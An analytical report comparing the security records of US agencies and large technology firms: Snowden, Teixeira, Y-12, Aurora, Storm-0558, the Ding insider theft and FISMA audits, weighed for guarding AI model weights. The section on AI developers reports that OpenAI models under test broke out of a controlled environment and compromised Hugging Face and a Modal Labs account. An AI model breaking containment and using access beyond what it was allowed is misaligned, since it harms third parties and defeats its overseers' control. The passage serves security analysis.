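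The NSA then promised to tighten control over administrators. The Pentagon's inspector general checked in 2016, three years after the best-known leak in the NSA's history, and found the work incomplete. The agency had not made all of its administrators use two forms of login, had not consistently locked its server racks, and had not reduced the number of people with special access as planned. RAND would later ask AI companies at its middle security levels to take some of these measures.

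Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked top secret reports without needing any special skill. He maintained computers for an intelligence unit and had access to reports that had nothing to do with his work. For more than a year from early 2022, he shared their contents with friends on the chat service Discord, at first by typing them out and later by posting photographs. The leak came to light in April 2023, after members of his group passed the images on and they spread to larger sites. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

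The Air Force inspector general concluded that Teixeira's superiors could have stopped him much sooner. They had caught him taking notes on intelligence reports and asking detailed questions about them, and had told him to stop. But some of them kept what they knew from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

A clearance is based on a person's past, and Snowden's past may have contained few warning signs, since by his own account he turned against the agency while he worked there. In Teixeira's case, colleagues saw warning signs but did not pass them on. A developer that hired only cleared staff would still need to monitor what they copied and have managers willing to report a colleague. It could do both without the government's help.

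### The break-in at Y-12

The strictest of RAND's security levels also depends on guards and walls, and government agencies' physical security has also sometimes been worse than its reputation. The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores much of the country's weapons-grade uranium. On 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences before dawn and reached the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans on the wall, splashed it with blood and hit it with hammers. Guards inside heard the hammering but assumed it was maintenance work.

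A month later, the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that sensors had detected the activists, but the guards were used to false alarms, and a camera that would have shown them the intruders had been broken for months. The officer who first reached the activists did not treat them as a threat. The contractor running the site and the one supplying the guards communicated badly, and federal officials had accepted temporary workarounds for broken equipment. Fourteen years later, DHS's analysts made much the same error as the guards when they dismissed the alerts on their network.

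The activists at Y-12 never got into the building that held the uranium. Breaking through its thick concrete walls and carrying off heavy metal would have been far harder than cutting fences. A thief in a data centre might need only a few minutes with the right machine, if the drives weren't encrypted. Walls would therefore protect a data centre less than they protected the uranium, and a guard response as slow as the one at Y-12 would matter more.

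### Classified and unclassified systems compared

A breach in November 2026 showed how different the CIA's networks are from one another. The agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, discovered that hackers had breached a system for analysing public information such as news and satellite images. A source told Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, that the exposure was limited and did not reach classified networks. It is not public how long the intrusion lasted or how the hackers got in, but Greig noted reports that they had used Artex, a Chinese-made platform that uses AI language models to automate parts of a break-in.

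Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that such a system is hard to secure because it has to stay open to the internet. Its contents may be public, he added, but an adversary who can see what the analysts search for learns what the United States cares about and what it has missed. AI developers also have to keep the machines that serve their customers open to the internet, which makes those machines hard to secure.

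| Case | System | Way in | Time before discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, 2014–15 | Unclassified | A contractor's credentials | About 11 months | OPM's new security tools |
| Treasury, 2024 | Unclassified | A supplier's key | Up to about three months | The supplier |
| DHS, 2026 | Unclassified | Not public | About three weeks | DHS, after two dismissed alerts |
| CIA tools, 2016 | Classified, isolated | Insider | Nearly a year | Publication by WikiLeaks |
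| NSA tools, by 2016 | Not public | Unknown | Perhaps three years | Publication by the thieves or their contacts |
| Snowden, 2012–13 | Classified | Insider | Up to a year | Newspapers |
| Teixeira, 2022–23 | Classified | Insider | More than a year | Spread of the images online |

Outsiders broke into the unclassified systems, and someone responsible for the system or its software eventually caught them. In the classified cases, the thieves already had access, and the agencies found out because the secrets became public. This partly supports the case for government security, because isolating a network appears to stop most people who would otherwise break in from abroad. It also shows a serious weakness in detection, since a foreign intelligence service that stole model weights would not publish them.

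Spies who secretly gave information to foreign states have gone undetected much longer than people who leaked it publicly. Aldrich Ames sold the CIA's secrets to Moscow for nine years before his arrest in 1994, and passed two lie-detector tests during that time. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow on and off for more than two decades. Both worked in counterintelligence, which is supposed to catch spies. The CIA's task force acknowledged a similar danger in 2017, when it wrote that the agency might never have learned of the stolen tools if the thief had given them to a foreign state.

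Isolating networks hasn't always kept outsiders out, either. In 2008 malicious software reached the American military's classified networks on a flash drive that someone had plugged into a laptop in the Middle East. William Lynn later said, as deputy defence secretary, that a foreign intelligence agency had put the software on the drive, and he called it the most significant breach of military computers until then. Even a network with no internet connection can depend on thousands of people not bringing in an infected device, which supports RAND's advice to use eight independent layers of security at its highest level.

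These cases do not show that clearances are useless, because a very large number of people hold them. More than four million Americans did in 2019. If one cleared person in 100,000 leaked something serious each year (an invented figure), four million people would produce 40 leaks a year, while a sealed facility with 200 staff would average one every 500 years. The real risk at such a facility would be much higher, because a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on those 200 people. Still, the government's record with insiders partly reflects how widely it shares its secrets. Teixeira could read reports that he had no reason to see, whereas a facility that held only model weights would not need to give someone like him access.

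Many of the government's failures also involved private firms. Snowden, Martin and the guards at Y-12 worked for contractors, and OPM's second intruder used a contractor's credentials. Other intruders got in through commercial software, as at the Treasury and in the SolarWinds and Microsoft email cases. Handing the weights to the government would therefore probably mean handing them to a mix of officials and companies, some of them less capable than the developer.

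### Secrets that stayed secret

Governments have also kept some very large secrets. At the height of the Second World War, nearly 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British centre that broke German codes. The Germans never realised that Britain was reading their messages, and the public did not learn the full story until 1974. The American Air Force flew its first stealth fighter in 1981 and did not acknowledge it until 1988. By the mid-1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997.

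Seven years of secrecy would be more than enough for model weights, but these examples are less reassuring than they look. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, gave decoded German messages to the Soviet Union during the war. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave Moscow the design of the atomic bomb while the Manhattan Project hid it from Germany, Japan and most of the American government. Both secrets were kept from the enemy and the public but reached the intelligence service that was trying hardest to get them, and people worry about this kind of attacker stealing weights. GCHQ did keep its mathematics secret, but it lost the advantage when academics in the United States rediscovered the work within a few years. An AI company could lose the advantage of its algorithmic insights in the same way, however well it guarded them.

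All of these are secrets that governments later chose to reveal or failed to keep. The public record omits secrets that are still safe and attacks that classified networks have stopped, which makes governments look less secure than they are. It also omits thefts that nobody has detected or that an agency has classified, which makes them look more secure. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger. Civilian agencies have to report major breaches to Congress, so their failures are easier to count than those of the intelligence agencies.

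Sometimes it isn't clear whether a breach took place. The NSA's highly classified internal network went down in November 2026. Starks included the NSA in a list of agencies that had suffered intrusions, but officials said no cyberattack had caused the outage, according to Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026). The officials may well be right, since technical failures hit airlines and banks at around the same time, but they would also have had good reason to deny a real attack.

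## Breaches of technology companies

Companies can also keep a breach secret unless the law or a journalist forces them to disclose it. Much of what outsiders know about security failures at the largest firms comes from two Chinese intrusions, one into Google in 2009 and one into Microsoft in 2023. Google's investigators have linked both to the same group.

### Operation Aurora and Google's rebuilding

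In mid-December 2009 Google found intruders in its corporate network. A month later, in *A new approach to China* (2010), Google announced that the attack had come from China, that the intruders had stolen intellectual property, and that they had targeted at least twenty other large companies. They seemed to want the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. According to Google, they got into only two, where they saw account details and subject lines but not the contents of messages.

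Current and former American officials later said that the intruders had also reached a database of court orders for the surveillance of Gmail users, according to The Japan Times (2013). Google had not mentioned this loss, which may have been more serious than what it had disclosed. Chinese intelligence could have learned from the orders which of its agents in the United States were under investigation, though it was unclear how much the intruders had learned.

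The campaign, known as Operation Aurora, hit more than two dozen companies, including Yahoo, Adobe, Morgan Stanley and Dow Chemical, but only Google both admitted the breach and publicly blamed China. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, said in a speech that the other companies either hadn't discovered the attacks or hadn't wanted to disclose them.

The group also studied companies' login systems. According to Google's account in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official inquiry into the attack on Microsoft, the intruders had looked for the systems' source code, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept the cryptographic keys. Someone who controls a login system doesn't need to steal passwords to pose as any user, including one who is allowed to open a company's most valuable files.

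Google then rebuilt much of its security. Its old defences were, in Walker's words, "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle", so anyone who got past the outer layer could reach a great deal inside. The replacement, called BeyondCorp, checks every request against the user's identity and the state of the device, even if the request comes from the office network. Security engineers call this approach zero trust. An intruder who takes over one laptop can then reach only what its owner could reach.

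Google also changed how its employees log in. An employee can be tricked into typing a password, or even a one-time code, into a fake website, and the thief can then enter both on the real one. In early 2017 Google began requiring all staff to use security keys, small USB devices that sign a message containing the address of the site the browser is visiting. The real site rejects a signature made for a fake site's address. Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to such a trick since then. This was Google's own count over about a year and a half, and it could not include takeovers that nobody had noticed.

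Google also redesigned what happens after login. Google's *A more secure alternative*, a sales paper from 2024, describes the steps:

1. The identity service checks the user and issues a credential, which it also records in a database.
2. The user's device presents the credential with every later request.
3. The service looks the credential up in the database, and if it is there, issues a short-lived ticket that works only inside Google's own systems.

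Someone who stole one of Google's signing keys could make a credential that looked genuine, but the database would have no record of it.

Google asked the NSA for help after the attack but did the rebuilding itself. The work was slow, and security keys became compulsory for all staff only about seven years after the break-in. A frontier developer founded in the past decade can start with these designs, many of which are now sold commercially, but it still has to apply them to a research organisation that changes every few months.

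### The key that opened Microsoft's email

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which has ties to the Chinese government, began reading mail on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. It got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon, who sat on the House Armed Services Committee. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board spent seven months on the case and interviewed 20 organisations. Its report is probably the most detailed public account of a successful state attack on a leading technology company.

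When a user logs in to a service like Exchange Online, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass that the browser sends with each request. Microsoft signs the token with a secret key. The mail server accepts any token with a valid signature without requiring the password again, so anyone who has the key can forge tokens for other users' accounts.

Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft meant to retire it in March 2021 but didn't. Its staff changed the consumer keys by hand, and they stopped doing so after one change contributed to a large cloud outage. Microsoft had no alarm for old keys that were still active.

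Even so, the key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one list, but it had not properly updated the software meant to distinguish them, so the mail system for organisations accepted passes signed with a consumer key. The group could have opened practically any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. Microsoft thought the group had limited itself to reduce the risk of discovery.

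Nobody has publicly established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, among them a malicious insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023 it announced a probable explanation: a signing system had crashed in 2021 and left the key in a file of debugging data, staff had moved the file to the ordinary corporate network, and the group had found it there through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a file containing the key. It told the Board this in November but did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

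Storm-0558 did breach the engineer's account. Microsoft had bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and given one of its engineers a corporate login, but Storm-0558 already controlled the engineer's device. Between April and August 2021, the group used it to search Microsoft's network for documents about identity systems. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected but has no direct evidence.

A company that doesn't know how a secret was stolen can't be confident that it has fixed the weakness. Microsoft could at least cancel its stolen key, which made the copies useless. An AI developer whose model weights were stolen couldn't cancel them, and if it didn't know how the theft happened, it wouldn't know whether the thief could steal its next model too.

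A signing key is also tiny compared with a weight file, so a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped its theft. Such a limit could still protect weights from an attacker with forged passes, unless the attacker could use those passes to turn the limit off.

### How the State Department caught it

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023, about a month after the first known access, the department's security team noticed something odd in its mail system. The next day, an alert the team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert compared the programs opening each mailbox with those that normally opened it.

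The analysts had reasons to ignore the alert, which had been wrong before and could have been triggered by normal activity. They investigated anyway and called Microsoft the same day. By 19 June they had found six compromised accounts, including those of people preparing for the secretary of state's visit to Beijing. Staff at the Department of Homeland Security showed worse judgement in 2026, when they dismissed two correct alerts.

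The alert depended on a log of every access to a mailbox, which Microsoft provided only at extra cost. The State Department had bought the more expensive licence, but few if any of the other victims had. The Commerce Department, which the group had entered by 6 June, learned of the breach from Microsoft on 23 June and could not see what had already happened, because Microsoft had never collected the older records. British investigators had the same problem. Having the log would not have been enough by itself, because the Board heard that few organisations studied it in any detail, and smaller ones would have struggled to do so.

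Microsoft needed another ten days to understand the attack. It first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or taken over devices, and recognised the forged tokens only on 26 June. Microsoft could then find the other victims, an advantage that no agency had. Its own systems no longer used the old key, so every appearance of the key in its records marked an intrusion. The government had legal power that Microsoft lacked, and its formal demand to an American hosting company produced a copy of the disk from a server the attackers had rented.

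A civilian agency was better at detection than one of the world's largest technology companies, at least in this case, and it used the company's own product. Neither did enough to protect the email, which the group had been reading for a month. At the earlier example rate of one megabyte per second, an attacker could remove about 2.7 terabytes in 31 days, which is more than a two-terabyte weight file.

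### Microsoft compared with other cloud providers

Outsiders can rarely compare the internal defences of leading technology companies. The Board interviewed the major American cloud providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Oracle, and compared their practices with Microsoft's. It found that the others had all worked to strengthen their login systems after Aurora, but Microsoft had not given this enough priority.

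| Control | Microsoft before the intrusion | Practice at other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a token is one the provider issued | Accepted tokens it had not issued | Google looks up most credentials in a database of those it issued |
| Replacing old signing keys | Stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021 | Google replaces keys automatically where possible |
| How much one key can open | One key for all consumer accounts and, because of the flaw, organisations too | Amazon gives each user or role its own keys, and Oracle gives each customer its own pair |
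| Whether a stolen pass works for anyone | Yes, with no proof that the holder is the rightful user | Amazon signs each request so that it permits only one specific action |
| Spotting forgeries by their format | No alarm for tokens that departed from its usual pattern | Some providers add private data to tokens, which a forger may leave out |
| Storing keys | Did not isolate the consumer keys well enough | At least one provider uses isolated key storage |

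The Board wrote that any of these measures would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. Each was already in use by at least one major provider, so Microsoft could not easily argue that they were impractical. The company had more than enough money and skilled engineers. It had automated key replacement for business customers but not yet for consumers. The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", and advised the company to consider delaying new features until security had improved.

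This is strong evidence that companies of similar size can differ greatly, and it weakens any argument that treats leading technology companies as a single group. It also fits the argument about incentives. One might have expected Microsoft's customers to punish it for exposing their mail, yet the company still postponed the work.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The descriptions of Google, Amazon and Oracle rest on the companies' own briefings, and the Board had no breach at any of them to investigate. A seven-month investigation of Amazon might have found old keys there too. The table also covers only login systems, which are the controls that failed at Microsoft. A comparison of other controls, such as defences against insiders, could rank the companies differently.

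The Board was not neutral either. Eight of its twelve members were federal officials, from agencies including the NSA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The other four came from a bank, a telecommunications company, a security non-profit and a policy organisation. None worked for a large cloud provider, but the government was Microsoft's customer and a victim of the attack, and it had chosen not to buy the better logs for most of its departments. Officials therefore had some reason to blame Microsoft. They did admit that the government's own rules for approving cloud services did not consistently require good handling of keys.

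Google used the findings to sell its products. In *CSRB report highlights the need for new approaches*, Manfra and Snyder (2024), who both worked for Google, praised the Board's work, urged governments not to depend on one supplier, and announced favourable prices for agencies that switched. They also disclosed that Google had given the Board unpublished details about Aurora. Those details may well be accurate, but they came from a competitor of Microsoft.

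In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), the NSA's representative on the Board, was more positive about Microsoft and reported seeing "significant effort" by the company to replace old technology and improve its basic security. The comparison describes practices around 2023, and Microsoft's may have improved a good deal since.

### Russian spies in Microsoft's own mail

While the Board was still investigating, Microsoft suffered another intrusion. In late November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, tried common passwords on a limited number of Microsoft accounts, making few attempts to avoid detection. One password worked on an old test account without multifactor login, and that account's permissions let the hackers get into corporate email.

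The hackers who broke into Microsoft's email read the messages of senior leaders and of security and legal staff, partly to find out what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after they got in, and disclosed the breach a week later. In March it announced that they were still using information from the emails to enter internal systems and some source code repositories. Because the stolen emails included correspondence with federal agencies, CISA issued an emergency directive.

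Multifactor login is part of SL1, RAND's lowest security level. Microsoft's defences as a whole were surely far better than SL1, but a large company has a huge number of accounts, and the SVR needed only one forgotten account. Nothing public suggests that the attack needed a zero-day or anything close to the resources of RAND's top attacker class.

Frontier developers are young companies, so they have fewer old systems to lose track of. But they rely on large cloud providers. OpenAI, for example, has rented much of its computing from Microsoft, so some of Microsoft's weaknesses could expose OpenAI too.

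### An insider at Google

Google's new login system could not stop an authorized employee from taking confidential files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, copied files about the chips and software in its AI supercomputers to a personal cloud account from May 2022 until the following spring. Prosecutors said he pasted text from the files into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid Google's monitoring. In 2023, while still working for Google, he founded a company in China called Zhisuan.

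Google caught him in December 2023, when it noticed further uploads. It then searched his earlier activity and found the rest. By then he had taken thousands of pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. There is no public evidence that he took any model weights.

In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's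 *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but upheld the trade-secret convictions.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to repay Google more than $189,000. Business Today (2026) reports that he was also fined $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500. In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

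If the judge was right, the theft is more worrying for Google, because a disorganised amateur spent about a year taking its confidential files before anyone noticed. An employee trained and directed by an intelligence service would presumably have done better. The theft gives some support to the critic on LessWrong who doubted that Google was secure against ordinary insiders, although Ding took documents, and Google may guard its model weights much more closely.

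The government's insiders went undetected for about as long. Google's failure was serious, but the company found Ding through its own monitoring, whereas the agencies learned about Snowden, Teixeira and the CIA's Schulte only after the agencies' secrets became public.

The prison sentences were very different. Schulte received 40 years, partly for other crimes, and Teixeira received 15. An engineer who takes a company's secrets to a start-up risks far less punishment than someone who leaks classified ones, which supports the argument that the state can deter insiders better than a company can. But Ding's files were less dangerous than many state secrets, and a court might punish the theft of frontier weights for a foreign government much more harshly.

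### AI developers and cloud firms

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the abilities of some of its most advanced models in what was meant to be a controlled environment. The models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to CNA's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026). A week later, *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the same software had also compromised an account at Modal Labs, a cloud firm.

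In this incident OpenAI was the source of the attack, and no one has reported that its own weights were copied out. The models only had to send commands, which takes far less data than copying a weight file. But OpenAI's controls on outgoing connections failed where it was deliberately testing dangerous abilities, and RAND's upper security levels depend heavily on such controls. If the test machines had access to the weights, an intruder who found the same opening might have been able to use it to copy them out.

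Other known breaches have been more ordinary:

- In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer data was involved. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.
- In November 2025 OpenAI announced that an intruder had taken names, email addresses and similar details of some of its business customers from Mixpanel, a supplier of web analytics.
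- In 2025 a hacker published user names from two old Oracle servers. Oracle insisted that its main cloud service was unaffected, and many customers found its statements confusing.
- In June 2025 criminals copied contact details for small businesses from a sales database that Google kept with Salesforce, another software company. The group was known for phoning employees and persuading them to approve a malicious program.

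The messaging breach was the most relevant to frontier AI. The discussions may have contained algorithmic insights, and OpenAI judged for itself whether the hacker worked for a foreign government. It may have been right, but a company has little access to intelligence that would help it judge this, and OpenAI gave up the easiest way to get some by not calling the FBI.

As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Weights have leaked from other developers. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the files online. In early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French developer had shared with the customer. In both cases the developer had given the files to outsiders, so no break-in was needed.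 A developer would also be giving the files to outsiders if it shared a copy with a government partner.

### What Google's record since Aurora is worth

Google has apparently had no publicly known repeat of Aurora, in which a foreign state broke into its internal network and stole its technology. This may be because its defences are strong, because it has missed later intrusions, or because it has not disclosed those it found.

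There is fairly good evidence that Google's defences are strong. The same group, or one close to it, attacked Google in 2009 and Microsoft in 2023, and by 2023 Google had a control that would probably have defeated the method used on Microsoft. Foreign intelligence services are also unlikely to have lost interest in Google, which is one of the most attractive targets in the world. The new login system protects against forged credentials and stolen passwords, but a determined state has other methods, including insiders and zero-days.

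Google has missed at least one operation by a state. In October 2013, documents from Snowden showed that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had been copying data from the private cables between Google's data centres. Much of the data on those cables was not encrypted. Google learned the details from journalists and hurried to finish encrypting the links. The case shows that Google may be spied on even when it has detected nothing. It doesn't show that China could have done the same, because the NSA and GCHQ were two of the most capable agencies in the world and had access to cables that few rivals could match.

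Google was unusually open about Aurora, but its disclosure left out the surveillance database. Fourteen years later, it still had unpublished details of the attack. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that could have exposed data on up to 500,000 users. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the flaw, but it didn't disclose it for about seven months, until The Wall Street Journal was about to report it.

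The law can allow such choices. Since December 2023, US rules have required publicly traded companies to disclose a breach within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A theft of source code or model weights that didn't reduce sales might not be material. Laws about personal data wouldn't apply to a weight file.

If Google noticed half of all serious state intrusions and half of those became public (both figures are invented), each intrusion would have a 75 per cent chance of staying unknown to outsiders. The chance that outsiders would have heard of none would be about 32 per cent (0.75 to the fourth power) if there had been four intrusions since Aurora, and about 6 per cent if there had been ten. On these assumptions, Google's record is decent evidence against frequent intrusions, but it is quite compatible with one or two, and a state attacker would need only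 one to copy a weight file.

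## What audits and breach statistics show

Well-known breaches are a poor guide to the security of systems with no known breach. American agencies also have a more systematic record, because the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires an independent audit of each agency's security every year, and many of the results are public. Technology companies don't have to publish anything similar, so comparisons between agencies and companies rely mostly on data from firms that sell security products.

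### How the yearly audits work

Each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with legal independence from its managers, carries out the audit or hires an outside firm to do it. The White House budget office (OMB) sets the questions. For fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, it set 25, covering ten areas such as login controls, staff training and incident response. Auditors grade the agency on a five-level scale, which CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) defines roughly as follows:

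| Level | Name | What the auditors find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc | Staff react to problems as they arise, without formal policies |
| 2 | Defined | Formal policies exist, but staff don't follow them consistently |
| 3 | Consistently implemented | Staff follow the policies, but the agency doesn't measure how well they work |
| 4 | Managed and measurable | The agency measures how well its policies work and changes them accordingly |
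| 5 | Optimized | The policies are routine, and the agency updates them as threats change |

OMB regards level 4 as effective, but an inspector general may call a programme effective at a lower level if that level suits the agency's risks.

These levels describe how well an agency manages its security, while RAND's describe which attackers an organization could withstand. An agency rises from level 3 to level 4 largely by measuring its own performance, which is useful but wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service.

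### What the auditors found

GAO, Congress's auditor, judged in *Cybersecurity* (2024) that agencies' implementation of the law was still "mostly ineffective". Inspectors general had rated only 8 of 23 large civilian agencies effective in fiscal year 2022. Two years earlier, they had rated 7 effective, according to HSToday, a news site on homeland security.

According to the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report* (2024) from CIGIE, the inspectors general's council, about 60 per cent of agencies had effective programmes, with little change between 2020 and 2023. This is much more favourable than GAO's figure. The most likely reason for the difference is that CIGIE also counted many small agencies, while GAO looked at the large ones.

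Individual audits show that an agency can earn a good overall grade and still fail to make a basic security control work. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached level 4 for fiscal year 2025, with that grade on 19 of the 25 questions. But EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) reports that the agency's tool for preventing data loss did not block what looked like social security and credit card numbers from leaving its network. A developer guarding model weights would care about outgoing data more than almost anything else on the list, though a tool that looks for card numbers is different from a cap on how much data can leave.

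The Department of Education also passed. *The U.S. Department of Education's Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014* (Department of Education OIG, 2025) presents an accounting firm's review of five of the department's systems, including a government version of Figma, a design program. Nine of the ten areas reached level 4. Control over who can log in and what they can open, the area where Microsoft failed badly in 2023, averaged only 3.33. Governance averaged 3.67, which the firm counted as level 4, as the rules allow.

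Other agencies did worse. The Small Business Administration had policies but did not apply them consistently, according to SBA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)*. It fell below the baseline in nine of ten areas, FedScoop reported, although it earned the top grade for responding to incidents. EPA OIG found that the Chemical Safety Board, a very small agency, stayed at level 2 for a second year. Auditors gave the Department of Veterans Affairs 19 recommendations, only two of them new, and the department did not accept them, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors.

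Officials sometimes dispute these verdicts. FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says* (2026) reports that an inspector general found basic weaknesses at the understaffed Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in October 2026, and that the bureau's chief information officer replied that the audit lacked context and ignored significant improvements. The complaint may be self-serving, but auditors also have some doubts about the method. GAO found in 2022 that unclear guidance had led inspectors to apply the ratings inconsistently, and that rating security only as effective or ineffective hid real differences between agencies. In 2024, agencies and inspectors told GAO that some of the questions did not accurately measure security, and that the scoring took too little account of an agency's size, staffing and risks.

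### Missed deadlines for particular controls

Checks of a single control are easier to interpret than an overall grade. In December 2024 CISA ordered civilian agencies to adopt secure settings for their cloud email and office software by June 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies lacked at least one mandatory setting, and 78 still did in February 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). The missing settings included multifactor login and the blocking of outdated login methods. The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its orders.

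The test was strict, because an agency failed if it missed even one setting. Microsoft would also have failed in late 2023, when Russian spies broke in through a forgotten account without multifactor login, but it had no inspector who would have published the failure before the breach.

GAO has found similar gaps elsewhere:

- In a 2025 survey, 22 of 23 agencies told GAO that a federal programme of monitoring tools had helped reduce their exposure to attack. However, 21 had not fully set up its features for network security and data protection, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025).
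- In GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), auditors examined eight cloud systems at four agencies. The agencies were fully monitoring the security of only three, partly because they did not always review the reports their cloud providers sent them. GAO warned that so small a sample cannot represent the whole government.
- In October 2026 GAO found that none of 24 agencies had fully adopted the practices it checked for moving to encryption that can resist quantum computers, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026).

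GAO's *Information Security* also lists 40 recommendations that GAO made in November 2026 on zero trust, the approach Google began adopting after the 2009 break-in. The Commerce Department, for example, still had to finish planning how to extend the approach across its systems. That is good evidence that Google is years ahead of some civilian departments in this one respect, and it fits the argument that agencies are slow to replace old systems.

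### What the incident total includes

Agencies reported 32,211 security incidents in fiscal year 2023, nearly 10 per cent more than the year before, according to GovExec's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024). GAO's summary web page, *Cybersecurity*, still gave the same total in the autumn of 2026.

Most of these incidents were minor, and 38 per cent were "improper usage", in which authorised people broke the rules for using a system, MeriTalk reported. Only 11, or about one in 2,900, were major. An agency could raise its total simply by recording its own staff's mistakes more strictly.

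The trend is uncertain as well. OMB counted 29,319 incidents in fiscal year 2022, but GAO's *Urgent Action Needed to Address Critical Cybersecurity Challenges Facing the Nation* (2024) gives 30,659 for the same year. Measured from GAO's figure, the increase in 2023 was 5 per cent, about half the increase measured from OMB's. Agencies had also become better at detecting incidents, which may explain part of the increase. OMB's *FY23 FISMA Report* (2024) relies mainly on agencies' own reports, so it can't include intrusions they missed.

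### Breach datasets that cover both sides

Verizon's yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* is the best-known dataset covering both governments and companies. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, combines its own cases with records from police forces, insurers, security firms and public disclosures. It distinguishes an incident, which threatens a system or its data, from a breach, in which an unauthorised person gets the data.

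Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report covered 12,195 breaches around the world. It assigned 946 to public administration and 784 to the information industry, which includes software makers and search engines. The difference does not show that governments are worse at security, because Verizon did not divide the breaches by the number of organisations in each group or the number of attacks they faced. Both groups also consist mostly of organisations unlike the NSA or Google, such as town councils and local courts in the first and newspapers and film studios in the second.

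The totals also depend heavily on who sends in records. Verizon counted 12,217 incidents in public administration in its 2024 edition and 1,422 a year later. The drop much more plausibly reflects a change in what contributors supplied than a nearly ninefold improvement in government security, and such a change could easily hide a difference of a fifth between two industries.

### How quickly each side fixes known flaws

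Patching speed is a fairer measure because researchers can look for the same flaw in many organisations at once. In November 2021 CISA began publishing a list of flaws that attackers were already using, and ordered civilian agencies to fix each one by a deadline, by default two weeks for new flaws and six months for older ones. Companies can read the list but don't have to meet the deadlines, so comparing them with agencies is a rough natural experiment.

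For *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), Bitsight, which sells security ratings, scanned the internet-facing systems of more than a million organisations during 2023 and recorded how long each flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities remained unfixed. Organisations missed CISA's deadlines about 60 per cent of the time. Federal civilian agencies were 56 per cent more likely than others to meet them, which would mean they did so roughly six times in ten. Technology firms were among the quickest to fix the flaws, but also among the most exposed to them.

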